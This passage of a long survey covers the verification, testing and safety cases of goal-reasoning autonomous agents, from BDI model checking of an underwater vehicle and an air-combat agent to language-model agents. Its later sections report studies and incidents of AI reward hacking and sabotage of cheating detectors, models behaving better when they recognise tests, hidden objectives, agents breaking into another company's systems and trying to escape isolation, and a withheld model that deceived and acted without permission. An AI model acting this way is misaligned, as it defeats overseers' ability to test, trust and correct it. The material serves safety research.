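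| It reaches its position or believes a thruster is broken, when any of three may fail | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| It reaches its position although thruster x may fail | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| The leader gets four satellites into a line | 1,381 | 18 minutes |
| The leader gets them from a square into a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

"Reaches its position" here means that the satellite eventually *believes* it is holding that position. For thruster x, the proof also assumes that the satellite always receives a plan when it asks for one, that carrying out the plan always works, that switching fuel lines always repairs the thruster, and that no breakage forces the satellite to abort. These assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. The check also shows that no permitted sequence of readings makes the agent's own program go wrong. The researchers wanted to let the other two thrusters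 fail as well, but the check became too large.

The errors they found are better evidence for the method. The program had no suitable response if a thruster broke after the satellite had aborted, or if a repaired thruster broke again. Neither kind of testing had revealed these gaps. The programmers added plans to close them.

Dennis and colleagues also showed how a proof about decisions can support a proof about the physical world. Other researchers had proved that cars don't collide if each accelerates freely only at a safe distance from the car ahead. Dennis and colleagues checked that their cruise-control agent accelerates only when it *believes* the distance is safe. Together, the two results rule out a collision if that belief is true and the physical model is accurate. Checking when the agent accelerates is also better than checking that it never believes it is in danger, because a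 car without sensors would pass the second check.

### Why testing misses such errors

*On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (Winikoff and Cranefield, 2014) counts the ways a BDI program can run. In such a program, each goal has several plans, and a plan may contain subgoals with plans of their own. When a plan fails, the agent tries another.

One of their examples has three levels of goals and two plans for each goal. Each plan at the lowest level is a single action. Every other plan has two subgoals, with one action before them, one between them and one after them. This small program has 21 goals, 42 plans and 62 actions, and it can run in 128 ways if nothing fails.

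Plan failures greatly change the number of possible executions. If each of a goal's two plans can succeed in $s$ ways and fail in $f$ ways, the goal can succeed in $2s(1+f)$ ways and fail in $2f^2$ ways, because the agent can try either plan first and, if it fails, try the other.

| Level of goal | $s$ for each plan | $f$ for each plan | Ways the goal can succeed | Ways it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
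| Lowest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 16 | 31 | 1,024 | 1,922 |
| Top | 1,048,576 | 3,019,651 | About $6.3 \times 10^{12}$ | About $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ |

A middle-level plan can fail in 31 ways, and the number of possible failures grows with each step. The first action can fail in 1 way and the first subgoal in 2. The first subgoal can succeed in 4 ways, so the second action can then fail in 4 ways and the second subgoal in $4 \times 2 = 8$. If both subgoals succeed, the last action can fail in 16 ways.

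Trying every path through this program would take almost 800 years at a thousand tests a second. This assumes that both plans are always applicable and that any action can fail, so a real program of this size may have far fewer paths. Exhaustive testing is still hopeless for most useful agents. Testers can run each of the 42 plans at least once with few tests, but they will miss errors that depend on a particular combination of failures, as both gaps in the satellite program did. These agents are so hard to test because they can recover from a failure by trying something else, an ability that also accounts for much of their usefulness.

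Model checking does better because many paths lead to the same state, and the checker needs to explore that state only once. In the diver example, more than a million sequences pass through just three states. But the number of states can also grow rapidly, as it did with the satellite's thrusters.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* describes five challenges. Three concern what people must give the verifier: a model of the environment, a property to check and a model of the system. For a goal-reasoning agent, the environment model may be wrong, the property incomplete and the system model out of date an hour after launch. The other two challenges are making verification fast enough and designing systems whose parts are correct from the start and still work safely together.

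### When the model of the environment is wrong

Dennis and colleagues avoid most assumptions about the environment by letting sensor readings arrive in any combination, which is cautious but makes verification slow. For a cruise-control agent with four yes-or-no readings, the verifier must consider 16 combinations each time the agent checks its sensors, including one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once. Designers can speed up verification by ruling that combination out, but the results then don't cover what happens if a driver presses both pedals.

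In *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), the designer writes each assumption once in a restricted language close to English, for example "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". A compiler then turns the assumption into both a restriction on what the model checker has to try and a runtime monitor that reports when the assumption fails.

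In the cruise-control example, the check confirmed that if the car ever believes the road is safe, it will from then on always believe either that the road is safe or that it is braking. This took 12 minutes and 7,378 states without assumptions, and four and a half minutes and 2,947 states with them. For a simulated Mars rover patrolling four points, the check ran out of memory without assumptions but finished in 51 seconds with them, after 10,438 states.

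They then changed the cruise control so that the driver could always override it. The program passed the check only on the assumption that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. In the simulator, a driver did accelerate unsafely, which could make the car crash, and the monitor reported the broken assumption as it happened. The monitor takes about half a millisecond per event, which is fast enough for most vehicles, but the car would still need a fallback controller to act on the report.

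Ferrando and colleagues made the rover's camera mast fail to open. The next expected event was a message that the mast had opened, so the monitor reported an error when the rover turned its wheels instead. If the rover had kept still and waited for the mast, the monitor would have reported nothing. The assumption that the mast will open therefore needs a deadline, as does the rule "eventually return".

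A monitor like this also relies on the sensors, so it can catch a false belief only if the belief contradicts an assumption. If the underwater vehicle's sonar misses a diver, the monitor will not flag "clear water", because that reading contradicts no assumption.

Dennis and colleagues proved that a search-and-rescue robot on a grid of nine squares will either believe it sees a person or visit every square. If its sensors and motors work and the person stays still, it will therefore find the person. If the person moves, the two may keep missing each other, and the proof no longer applies. A position sensor could reveal a faulty motor, but no monitor on the robot could detect that a person it had never seen had moved. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends choosing assumptions that the system can check efficiently while it runs, even if they are stronger than necessary. The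 designers might therefore assume that the robot's sensors cover the whole grid at once, since the robot can at least detect when one of them stops working.

### Intent that nobody wrote down

Proving the wrong property can be worse than proving nothing, because it makes people confident in an agent that may be unsafe. In the diver example, "never adopts" and "never has" sound almost the same, but a program that would endanger divers satisfies one of them.

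*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* suggests specifying what the whole system must do, which is usually easier than specifying each part. For example, "stay at least 100 metres from any diver" is clear, even though nobody can write an exact definition of what a diver looks like on sonar. When people can't state a rule, software can propose one from examples of acceptable behaviour, an approach called specification mining. It can only find rules that the examples follow, so examples from a vehicle that has never encountered a diver provide no evidence about how to treat one.

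Operators also have to understand the properties that engineers prove for them. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes translating the formulas into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they wanted. Showing operators some runs that the formulas permit would probably help too. An operator who approved the rule about divers might still object to a run in which the vehicle starts and abandons its survey twenty times in a row.

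Both techniques can reveal a misunderstanding, and a strange run may remind an operator of something they forgot to say, but neither technique can show that the requirements are complete. Vassev's list of autonomy requirements prompts engineers to look for gaps, but it can't show that none remain.

### Goals and models that change after the check

Designers can verify how an agent treats every goal on a fixed list, but that list won't include a goal the agent invents at sea. AJPF's property language can't directly express "for every goal". When Dennis and colleagues write a property for every square on a grid, it is shorthand for nine separate properties.

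Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, describe agents that have the same problem. Each agent's goal manager selects from predefined goals, but another part of the agent can create new goals as conditions change. Sifakis and Harel argue that traditional model-based methods can't cope with the complexity of whole autonomous systems, and that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate one. This doesn't really contradict Dennis and colleagues, who verify only the decision-making component and assume that somebody else will deal with the rest. But it means that verifying the goal reasoner is a small part of showing that a vehicle is safe.

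Designers can reduce the dependence on a list of goals in two ways. They can check properties that don't mention goals, such as "the vehicle never dives unless it believes it has enough charge to return". They can also treat the part that generates goals as another unpredictable input, and let the checker generate any goal of a known type at any time. Each type adds states to check, and the proof still doesn't cover goals of a wholly new type. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually use such techniques itself to check whether a new plan would break its safety rules before adopting it.

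An agent that learns also changes its model of the world. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) sets out a plan to extend Gwendolen for agents that adapt. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) goes further by having the agent use a model checker during the mission. The agent's program is translated automatically into a probabilistic model, which the agent uses to predict the likely consequences of its options before it chooses. This is attractive for goal reasoning because the agent could check the consequences of a goal it had only just formed. But if the model is wrong, even precise predictions may not hold in the real world.

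Such an answer can be almost meaningless if it rests on little data. Suppose the underwater vehicle has met one dangerously strong current in 50 dives and estimates the risk at 2% per dive. That gives an 18% chance of meeting at least one in the next ten dives. But the 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from 0.05% to about 11% per dive, so the chance over ten dives could be below 1% or above 65%. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* therefore recommends models that store a range for each learned probability, so that the verifier can include the uncertainty in its answer.

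Probabilities also make verification harder. Engineers might want to verify that an operator will eventually trust the vehicle, with a probability of at least 90%, to finish its survey. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, developed a logic for such statements about probabilistic beliefs, goals and trust. They proved that no algorithm can decide all of them. In their logic, a person's beliefs depend on everything that has happened so far, so the number of situations to consider is infinite. They also found restricted versions of the logic that a computer can check, some of them efficiently. Designers may therefore have to verify a restricted version of the property they care about.

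### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Suppose an underwater vehicle carries a secret chart of a minefield but has no long-range radio, and a communications buoy has a radio but no chart. Neither can broadcast the chart alone, but they can do it together if the vehicle can send files to the buoy.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a formal version of this. Let $cl(A)$ be everything that a system with the capabilities $A$ can eventually do. If $u_1$ is having the chart, $u_2$ is having the radio and $f$ is the forbidden broadcast, which requires both, then:

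$$cl(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\} \qquad cl(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\} \qquad cl(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}$$

Each part is safe on its own because it can't reach $f$, but the parts combined can reach it and so are unsafe. Checking parts separately, however carefully, therefore can't guarantee in general that a team is safe.

The proof is correct, though Spera acknowledges that the effect is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. How far the result applies to a real team depends on three assumptions. The first is that a system never loses a capability, the second is that a team can use everything any member has, and the third is that somebody knows every forbidden outcome and every rule by which capabilities combine. If the buoy accepts only short position reports, the vehicle can't pass on the chart, so the second assumption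 fails, as the designers want. The third is more doubtful for language-model agents, since nobody has a complete list of what two of them could do together.

Spera also analysed 900 runs of software agents from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This is only weak evidence of danger, because most tasks that need two tools are harmless.

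The best available remedy is to state what passes between the parts and check that too. Dennis and colleagues did this with two rescue robots. They checked that the searching robot sends a message when it finds somebody, and separately that the lifting robot frees a person when it receives such a message. By also assuming that every message arrives, they could prove that the lifter will eventually believe the person is free. Each check stayed small because it covered only one robot. In the satellite study, they noted that their proofs didn't cover unknown agents or corrupted messages. For the chart, designers would have to check every kind of message the vehicle can send, including any it might later learn to send.

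### Language-model agents have no goal variable

To check whether an agent has a certain goal, AJPF searches the agent's stored set of goals. A language-model agent has no such set, because its goals are only implicit in its text and internal activity. An engineer could write a program that rejects any to-do list with a forbidden item, but it would check only the list, not the agent's goals.

Researchers have to infer an agent's goal, and behaviour alone is rarely enough to identify it. An agent asked to repair a program might have learned to make programs work, or to make their tests pass. Both goals lead to the same actions whenever the tests are good. To find out which one the agent learned, researchers have to think of this difference and give the agent a program with a faulty test.

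It is also hard to know how much behaviour the tests have covered. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats each run as a path of actions and tools and borrows a formula from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they haven't yet seen from how many they have seen only once or twice:

$$\text{estimated paths} = d + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of different paths observed, $f_1$ the number seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. If testers observe 40 paths, 20 of them once and 5 twice, the estimated total is $40 + 400/10 = 80$, so they have seen about half of the paths. *AgentAssay* warns that an open-ended agent may have infinitely many paths. Two runs can also follow the same path for different reasons, so even full coverage wouldn't reveal the agent's goal.

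Goals that models learn in training can extend to unrelated situations in ways their trainers didn't intend. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class didn't do this. The code was just as insecure, so the first model must have learned something from the apparent motive as well.

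In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks where it could get a high score by cheating. They first gave the model information about how to cheat. After it learned to do so, in about 12% of trials it also sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it acted as an agent, so an evaluator who tested only conversations would have missed it.

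Tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises one. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. Their training reduced hidden rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the trained model mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it broke fewer rules in those runs, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

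By early 2026, models' recognition of tests had begun to prevent some evaluations. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the outside evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude's alignment because the model's output in preliminary tests so often included statements that it was being tested. A BDI program can't pass verification and then behave badly on an untested kind of input, because AJPF explores every input the verification model allows.

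Studying a model's internal activity may help when the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In work reported in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (2025), Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then behaved worse, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat better than it was.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) also tested whether such methods can uncover a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging evidence for audits with full access. But the teams knew there was something to find,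 and the researchers who had planted the goal could tell them when they had found it. Someone auditing an ordinary model has neither advantage, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether the model has no hidden goal or the audit missed it.

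## Testing the agent and making the case for deployment

A model checker can prove that the underwater vehicle retreats whenever it believes a hostile vessel is near. The designers have to test the vehicle to find out how often that belief is right and whether the operator would want a retreat. They then have to decide whether the results justify sending it out alone.

### Events that should and shouldn't change the goal

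Testers of an ordinary robot can record whether it reached its goal, but that isn't enough when the robot can change the goal. A vehicle that ignored every surprise would pass any test in which all the surprises were harmless, and one that fled from everything would pass any test in which every vessel was hostile. A set of tests therefore needs both kinds of event, preferably in pairs that differ in a single fact. An invented set for the underwater vehicle might include these:

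| Event | Expected response | Mistake it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Engine noise without pings | Continue the survey | Fleeing from a neutral vessel |
| Engine noise with active pings | Retreat to the safe point | Missing a threat |
| Pings stop because the vessel leaves | Resume the survey | Never resuming |
| Pings stop but the vessel stays | Keep away | Treating silence as safety |
| Pings continue for three hours | Go home after two | Circling until the battery is flat |
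| Pings start when charge is at the reserve | Go home at once | Ranking the retreat above the return |

The current vehicle would probably fail the fourth test, because its designers made it infer from silence that no hostile vessel remains. The people who wrote that rule might not think to test it, so operators should help choose the test events.

Testers also need to try both sides of any threshold. The Tactical Battle Manager (TBM), an air-combat agent from Aha's group, changes its goal if a hostile aircraft starts to attack it from within a set distance, and ignores attacks that start further away. If the threshold were 60 kilometres, testers could place the aircraft at 59 and 61. With a sensor error of 2 kilometres, the agent might change its goal or ignore the attack in either test, and its designers would have to decide whether it was worse to ignore an attack from inside the threshold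 or to respond to one from outside it.

For each event, testers should score the chosen goal separately from the outcome. Suppose the underwater vehicle misses a ping and carries on, but the hostile vessel happens not to notice the vehicle and it completes its survey. The outcome looks perfect. Testers who also record what the agent detected, how it explained the discrepancy and which goal it formed would find the mistake and the step that caused it.

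Test scores can mislead if the mix of events in the test differs from the mix the agent will meet in use. If half the vessels in a test are hostile, a vehicle that flees from 5% of the neutral ones looks quite reliable. But if it meets 990 neutral vessels and 10 hostile ones at sea, it will make about 50 needless retreats and at most 10 useful ones. Testers should therefore report separately how often the vehicle flees from neutral vessels and how often it fails to flee from hostile ones, so that operators can apply both rates to the mix of vessels they expect.

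### The underwater vehicle's trials

The Naval Research Laboratory group tested its underwater vehicle in a scenario that Wilson and colleagues call notional. In the simulator, a surface vessel started in the middle of the survey region, waited long enough for the underwater vehicle to encounter it, and left towards one of two end points. The researchers randomly varied whether the vessel was hostile or neutral, along with other conditions such as its route. Aha reports that the underwater vehicle responded appropriately in all 25 simulated trials.

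The group then ran six trials in the water at its site on Chesapeake Bay, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. The vehicle travelled at the surface or 0.75 metres below it and again responded correctly every time. Roberts, Borrajo and colleagues (2018) write in *Special Issue on Goal Reasoning* that they knew of no earlier example of goal-driven autonomy running on an underwater vehicle.

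The water trials still used a simulated surface vessel. The agent received sounds already labelled as engine noise or active pings, so the trials did not test whether sonar could distinguish them. The trials showed that the agent could run on the vehicle's small processor and steer it through real water. However, the water was calm, and the mission was too short for much error to build up in the vehicle's estimate of its position. The group planned harder tests with real sensors, interference, hardware faults and several surface vessels.

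### What a perfect record shows

Suppose the vehicle has the same probability $p$ of responding wrongly in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ correct responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a perfect record would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
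|---|---|
| 3 (hostile vessels, in the water) | 63% |
| 6 (all water trials) | 39% |
| 25 (all simulated trials) | 11% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

These bounds are the highest failure rates the trials can't rule out, not estimates of the vehicle's true failure rate, which may be far lower. If the vehicle met five vessels on each mission and had an 11% chance of responding wrongly to each, it would make at least one mistake on about 45% of missions.

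The number of trials needed also rises if the vehicle fails a trial. With one failure, testers would need 473 trials instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1%. If they fixed the fault, they would have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program. At two trials a day, 299 water trials would take about five months, and if the vehicle learned during that time, the system being tested would keep changing.

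A simulator could run 299 trials overnight, but the bound would then apply only to the simulator. In either setting, the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred dives in the same calm bay would provide little evidence about rough water, and repeating nearly the same encounter isn't much better than running it once. Designers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with the results of water trials. Aha's group had a simulator that closely matched how its vehicle moves, but a simulator that supplies perfect labels for every sound can't show how the vehicle handles wrong labels.

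It therefore makes sense to test a wide range of events in the simulator and save the water trials for checking the assumptions the simulator depends on. The designers would learn more from a few dives with a real boat and a working sonar than from another hundred simulated pings.

### Removing components from an air-combat agent

The group tested the TBM much more extensively than the underwater vehicle. The TBM controls drones that fly as wingmen to a human pilot in simulated battles, where the two sides start far beyond visual range. It represents a goal as a set of preferred values for several desires, such as keeping itself safe and disrupting enemy movements. Seven detectors check for discrepancies, including incoming missiles, low fuel and enemy aircraft that have become easy targets. Rules determine whether a discrepancy warrants a new goal. The planner then simulates possible plans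 and chooses the one it predicts will best achieve the goal.

To measure each component's contribution, the researchers replaced that component with a simpler one and had the full TBM fight the simplified TBM. They replaced components rather than deleting them because an agent with no planner would lose for uninteresting reasons. Each battle had four aircraft on each side. The researchers generated 100 random starting positions and ran each one twice, with the sides swapped, for 200 trials per opponent. A team won by destroying the whole opposing team within 20 minutes.

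| Opponent | Full TBM won | Full TBM lost | Neither won |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBM that targets only the nearest enemy | 118 | 54 | 28 |
| TBM that plans only direct routes | 106 | 67 | 27 |
| TBM with random predictions | 112 | 50 | 38 |
| TBM that stops recognising enemy behaviour after 15 seconds | 99 | 63 | 38 |
| TBM that detects only incoming missiles | 124 | 53 | 23 |
| TBM with all five simplifications | 127 | 50 | 23 |
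| RIPR, an agent written with former fighter pilots | 165 | 5 | 30 |

The full TBM significantly outperformed every opponent. Simplifying the discrepancy detectors alone hurt the agent almost as much as simplifying everything. Aha reports that the full agent changed its goals about five times as often as the one that detected only missiles. This suggests that noticing more reasons to change goals helped the full agent win, although some discrepancies led only to a new plan for the same goal.

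The result against RIPR is harder to interpret. Even with all five simplifications, the TBM beat RIPR 133 wins to 23, so the more sophisticated components can't account for the whole difference. None of the simplified versions turned off goal changes completely, so these tests don't isolate the benefit of changing goals either.

Designers could use the same method to test safeguards. They could remove the underwater vehicle's list of permitted goals in the simulator and count how many forbidden goals it adopts. If it still adopts none, either another safeguard prevents those goals or the tests never create situations that would lead the vehicle to adopt them. Without this check, a safeguard could pass hundreds of trials in which it never had to block a goal.

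### Why winning doesn't measure operator intent

The TBM's initial goal was to destroy all the enemy aircraft while minimising its own team's losses. The win count does not measure those losses. Against the version with all five simplifications, the full TBM lost 545 of the 800 aircraft it flew. Excluding the 50 defeats, it still lost an average of 2.3 of its four aircraft per trial. A commander might accept those losses to protect a city but not to gain a few minutes' control of empty airspace, and the win count would be the same in both cases.

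An agent can also win by abandoning its task. The appearance of an easier target was the second most common trigger for a new goal in the TBM's trials. Suppose a pilot tells a drone to stay with a tanker aircraft, and the drone leaves to shoot down an exposed enemy. If the tanker survives, the drone's score improves even though it disobeyed the pilot.

A better measure would compare each choice of goal with what the operator wanted at the time. Before the mission, the pilot could state what matters most and what the drones must avoid. Testers could then pause recorded missions whenever the agent changed its goal, and at a sample of moments when it didn't. At each pause, they would show experienced pilots what the agent knew and ask which goals would have been acceptable. They would not reveal how the battle ended, because a reckless choice looks better after a win.

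Suppose the pilots judge 200 such moments. The agent changed its goal in 40 of them, and the pilots rejected 6 of the new goals. In the other 160, the pilots thought it should have changed its goal in 8. The pilots therefore agreed with the agent 93% of the time, but found 15% of its goal changes unacceptable. Testers should report both figures and describe the worst mistakes, since shooting at the wrong aircraft is much more serious than returning early to refuel. If the pilots often disagree with one another, the briefing probably left out something important.

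The group also tested the TBM with fighter pilots, who each led one to three of its drones in the simulator. Their feedback was mostly favourable, and they found that the drones reduced their workload and made missions easier to complete. Aha gives no figures for these assessments. The feedback is useful evidence that pilots could work with the agent, but the transparency experiments showed that people can trust an agent more while using it worse. A stronger test would include deliberately bad goal changes and record how many the pilots noticed in time to correct.

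### What an assurance case contains

By this stage, designers may have proofs, simulations, water trials and pilots' opinions, but none of these is enough by itself to justify deployment. An assurance case combines them in a structured argument. Engineers usually call it a safety case when it concerns safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could also help companies and governments manage the most capable AI systems.

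A case has claims, evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. It should also record any unresolved doubt. For example, the underwater vehicle's designers might claim that it won't enter a shipping lane. Their evidence could be a verified shield and measurements of the local currents. The argument would be that the shield checks every command and allows for a stronger current than anyone has measured there. The remaining doubt might be that all the measurements come from summer, which an operator would need to know before sending the vehicle out in winter.

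In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI systems. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible and aimed for a clear argument that others could check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. The calculation for the vehicle's trials gives such a bound for a much smaller harm and shows how much evidence even a modest bound requires.

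*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a seminar of engineers and researchers. The participants agreed that safety is a property of a whole system, so an accurate neural network isn't safe or unsafe by itself. They thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, but they knew of successful attempts to verify decision-making and path planning. For the underwater vehicle, this suggests using proofs for the goal reasoner and tests for the sonar.

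### A case for the underwater vehicle

The main claim has to include the conditions of use. An invented one might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe to survey a particular bay alone for up to ten hours, in currents of up to one metre per second, with a recovery boat on call. Somebody with authority over the mission also has to define "acceptably" by deciding how often each kind of harm may occur. The designers could then divide the claim into parts:

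| Claim | Suitable evidence | Likely remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle adopts only permitted goals | Model checking of its goal rules | The list may not match what the operator wants |
| It stays in its area with enough charge to return | A synthesised controller, a battery monitor and trials in strong currents | A current may exceed the assumed maximum |
| Its sonar distinguishes pings from engine noise | Recordings and trials with real vessels | Unfamiliar equipment may sound different |
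| It retreats when it should and not otherwise | Simulated and water trials that score the goal | Real encounters may differ from the trials |
| Operators can recognise and correct a bad goal change | Trials with operators and deliberate mistakes | Operators may pay less attention on long missions |
| It obeys a stop command | Model checking and tests of the radio link | Commands may not reach it under water |

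The published trials provide only part of the evidence needed for the fourth claim. That may be enough for some uses, because the claims support one another. If the vehicle reliably stays in its area and returns with charge to spare, the operator loses only part of a survey to a needless retreat. An operator could accept a failure rate of up to 11% for that mistake, but not for one that might injure a diver. Designers can therefore reduce the testing they need by limiting the harm a wrong goal can do.

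Engineers shouldn't assume that safeguards will fail independently. Suppose the controller, the monitor and the shield each miss one boundary violation in 100. If their failures were independent, all three would miss only one in a million. But if they share a position sensor that is badly wrong in one case in 1,000, all three may miss a violation about that often. The case for deployment should list what the safeguards share, since engineers can easily overlook this when a different team builds each one.

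The people who write a case usually want to deploy the system, and they may look harder for supporting evidence than for reasons to doubt it. A separate reviewer should try to refute the argument, and a named person should accept responsibility for each doubt that remains. If a doubt is too serious to accept, the designers can collect more evidence or narrow the main claim. For example, they could limit the vehicle to waters without hostile vessels until they have tested its sonar on real pings.

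Troubitsyna and colleagues also explain that a case for an autonomous system has to change as the system and its surroundings change. If the operator added "inspect a passing vessel" to the permitted goals, the designers would have to recheck at least the first two claims and add one about collisions. Software can help trace such effects, but safety cases have no standard structure. Some researchers treat a case as a model that a computer can evaluate, while others use it mainly to help people communicate. An agent that changes often probably needs a case that serves both purposes, since a computer can find every claim that depends on the old list of goals but can't judge whether the operator will like the new one.

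### Military standards and weapons

A naval vehicle would also have to satisfy military safety standards. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, engineers identify hazards and assess how severe and likely each one is. CRUSER's *Beyond Human Error*, from a robotics research consortium at the Naval Postgraduate School, argues that this approach is inadequate for human-machine teams with advanced autonomy. It describes no current method for turning a condition that a whole system must maintain into software requirements that engineers can verify, particularly when people are part of the system. It also calls for clearer responsibility for what a team does, because commanders who remain responsible will avoid even advanced systems they don't trust.

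This is a short project description, so it's only weak evidence of how the standard performs in practice. But the criticism seems right for teams, even though controller synthesis can already turn some conditions, such as staying inside an area, into verified software for a single vehicle. Suppose the underwater vehicle retreats correctly while divers are relying on it to warn them of mines. No component has failed, so engineers have no fault to assign a probability to. The danger comes from the vehicle's new goal combined with what the divers expect it to do.

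For weapons, the US military's Directive 3000.09 also requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The directive wouldn't apply to an unarmed survey vehicle, but it would matter for any real aircraft based on the TBM, which selects targets and fires missiles in simulation. If a pilot approves an attack on one aircraft and the agent switches to an easier target, the pilot's judgement may not cover the second attack. An assurance case would have to state which changes of target need new approval, and the number of battles won wouldn't be evidence for that claim. One of the results CRUSER hopes for is better guidance for assessing systems under the directive.

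### Safety cases for language models

Language-model agents can cause harm before anyone deploys them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, therefore proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case but calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

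OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier AI safely cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should set thresholds that block a run and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the training run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it could also encourage them to leave doubts out of the case.

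The guidelines partly address that problem by calling for recorded dissent and a complete account of the remaining risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), welcomes them but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which seems sensible for any goal-reasoning agent. If a shield stops the underwater vehicle from entering a shipping lane, the attempt is still evidence against the claim that the vehicle chooses its goals well.

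As The Indian Express notes, the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a broader process. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model because it is less confident in the model's behaviour at that stage. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the isolation.

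The process has already affected one release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to thezvi's account of a newspaper interview with the company's head of safety systems, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in these tests, went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The tests measured more than task completion, much as a good test of the TBM would measure more than its wins. The decision is stronger evidence than the guidelines that the reviews matter, but outsiders could judge the reviews properly only if OpenAI published a complete case with its evidence and remaining doubts.

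Such a case would also have to account for models that recognise tests. The formula for the vehicle's trials assumes the agent behaves the same in trials as in real use. If a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, 299 runs without a failure would support a failure rate below 1% only for situations it thinks are tests.

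## Supervising the agent in operation

The proofs and trials behind an assurance case end before the mission starts. At sea, the underwater vehicle will still meet events that nobody tested, and it matters a great deal whether its operator can step in. Aha distinguishes operators who are constantly available from those whom the agent can reach only intermittently or not at all. One mission can include all of these conditions, so designers need a rule for each. An invented set for the vehicle might be:

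| Operator | Goals the vehicle may adopt | What it reports | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Permitted goals unless the operator objects; others with approval | Each change and its reason, before acting if there is time | After two minutes, it treats the operator as reachable with delay |
| Reachable with delay | Permitted goals, but it asks first when a mistake would cost more than the question | The question, the deadline for a reply and what it will do without one | It does what it announced |
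| Out of reach | Permitted goals whose effects somebody can undo | Every change, at the next contact | It goes home at a fixed time |

The vehicle has the widest choice of goals when the operator is present and the narrowest when it is alone, because nobody is there to correct its mistakes.

### When the operator is present

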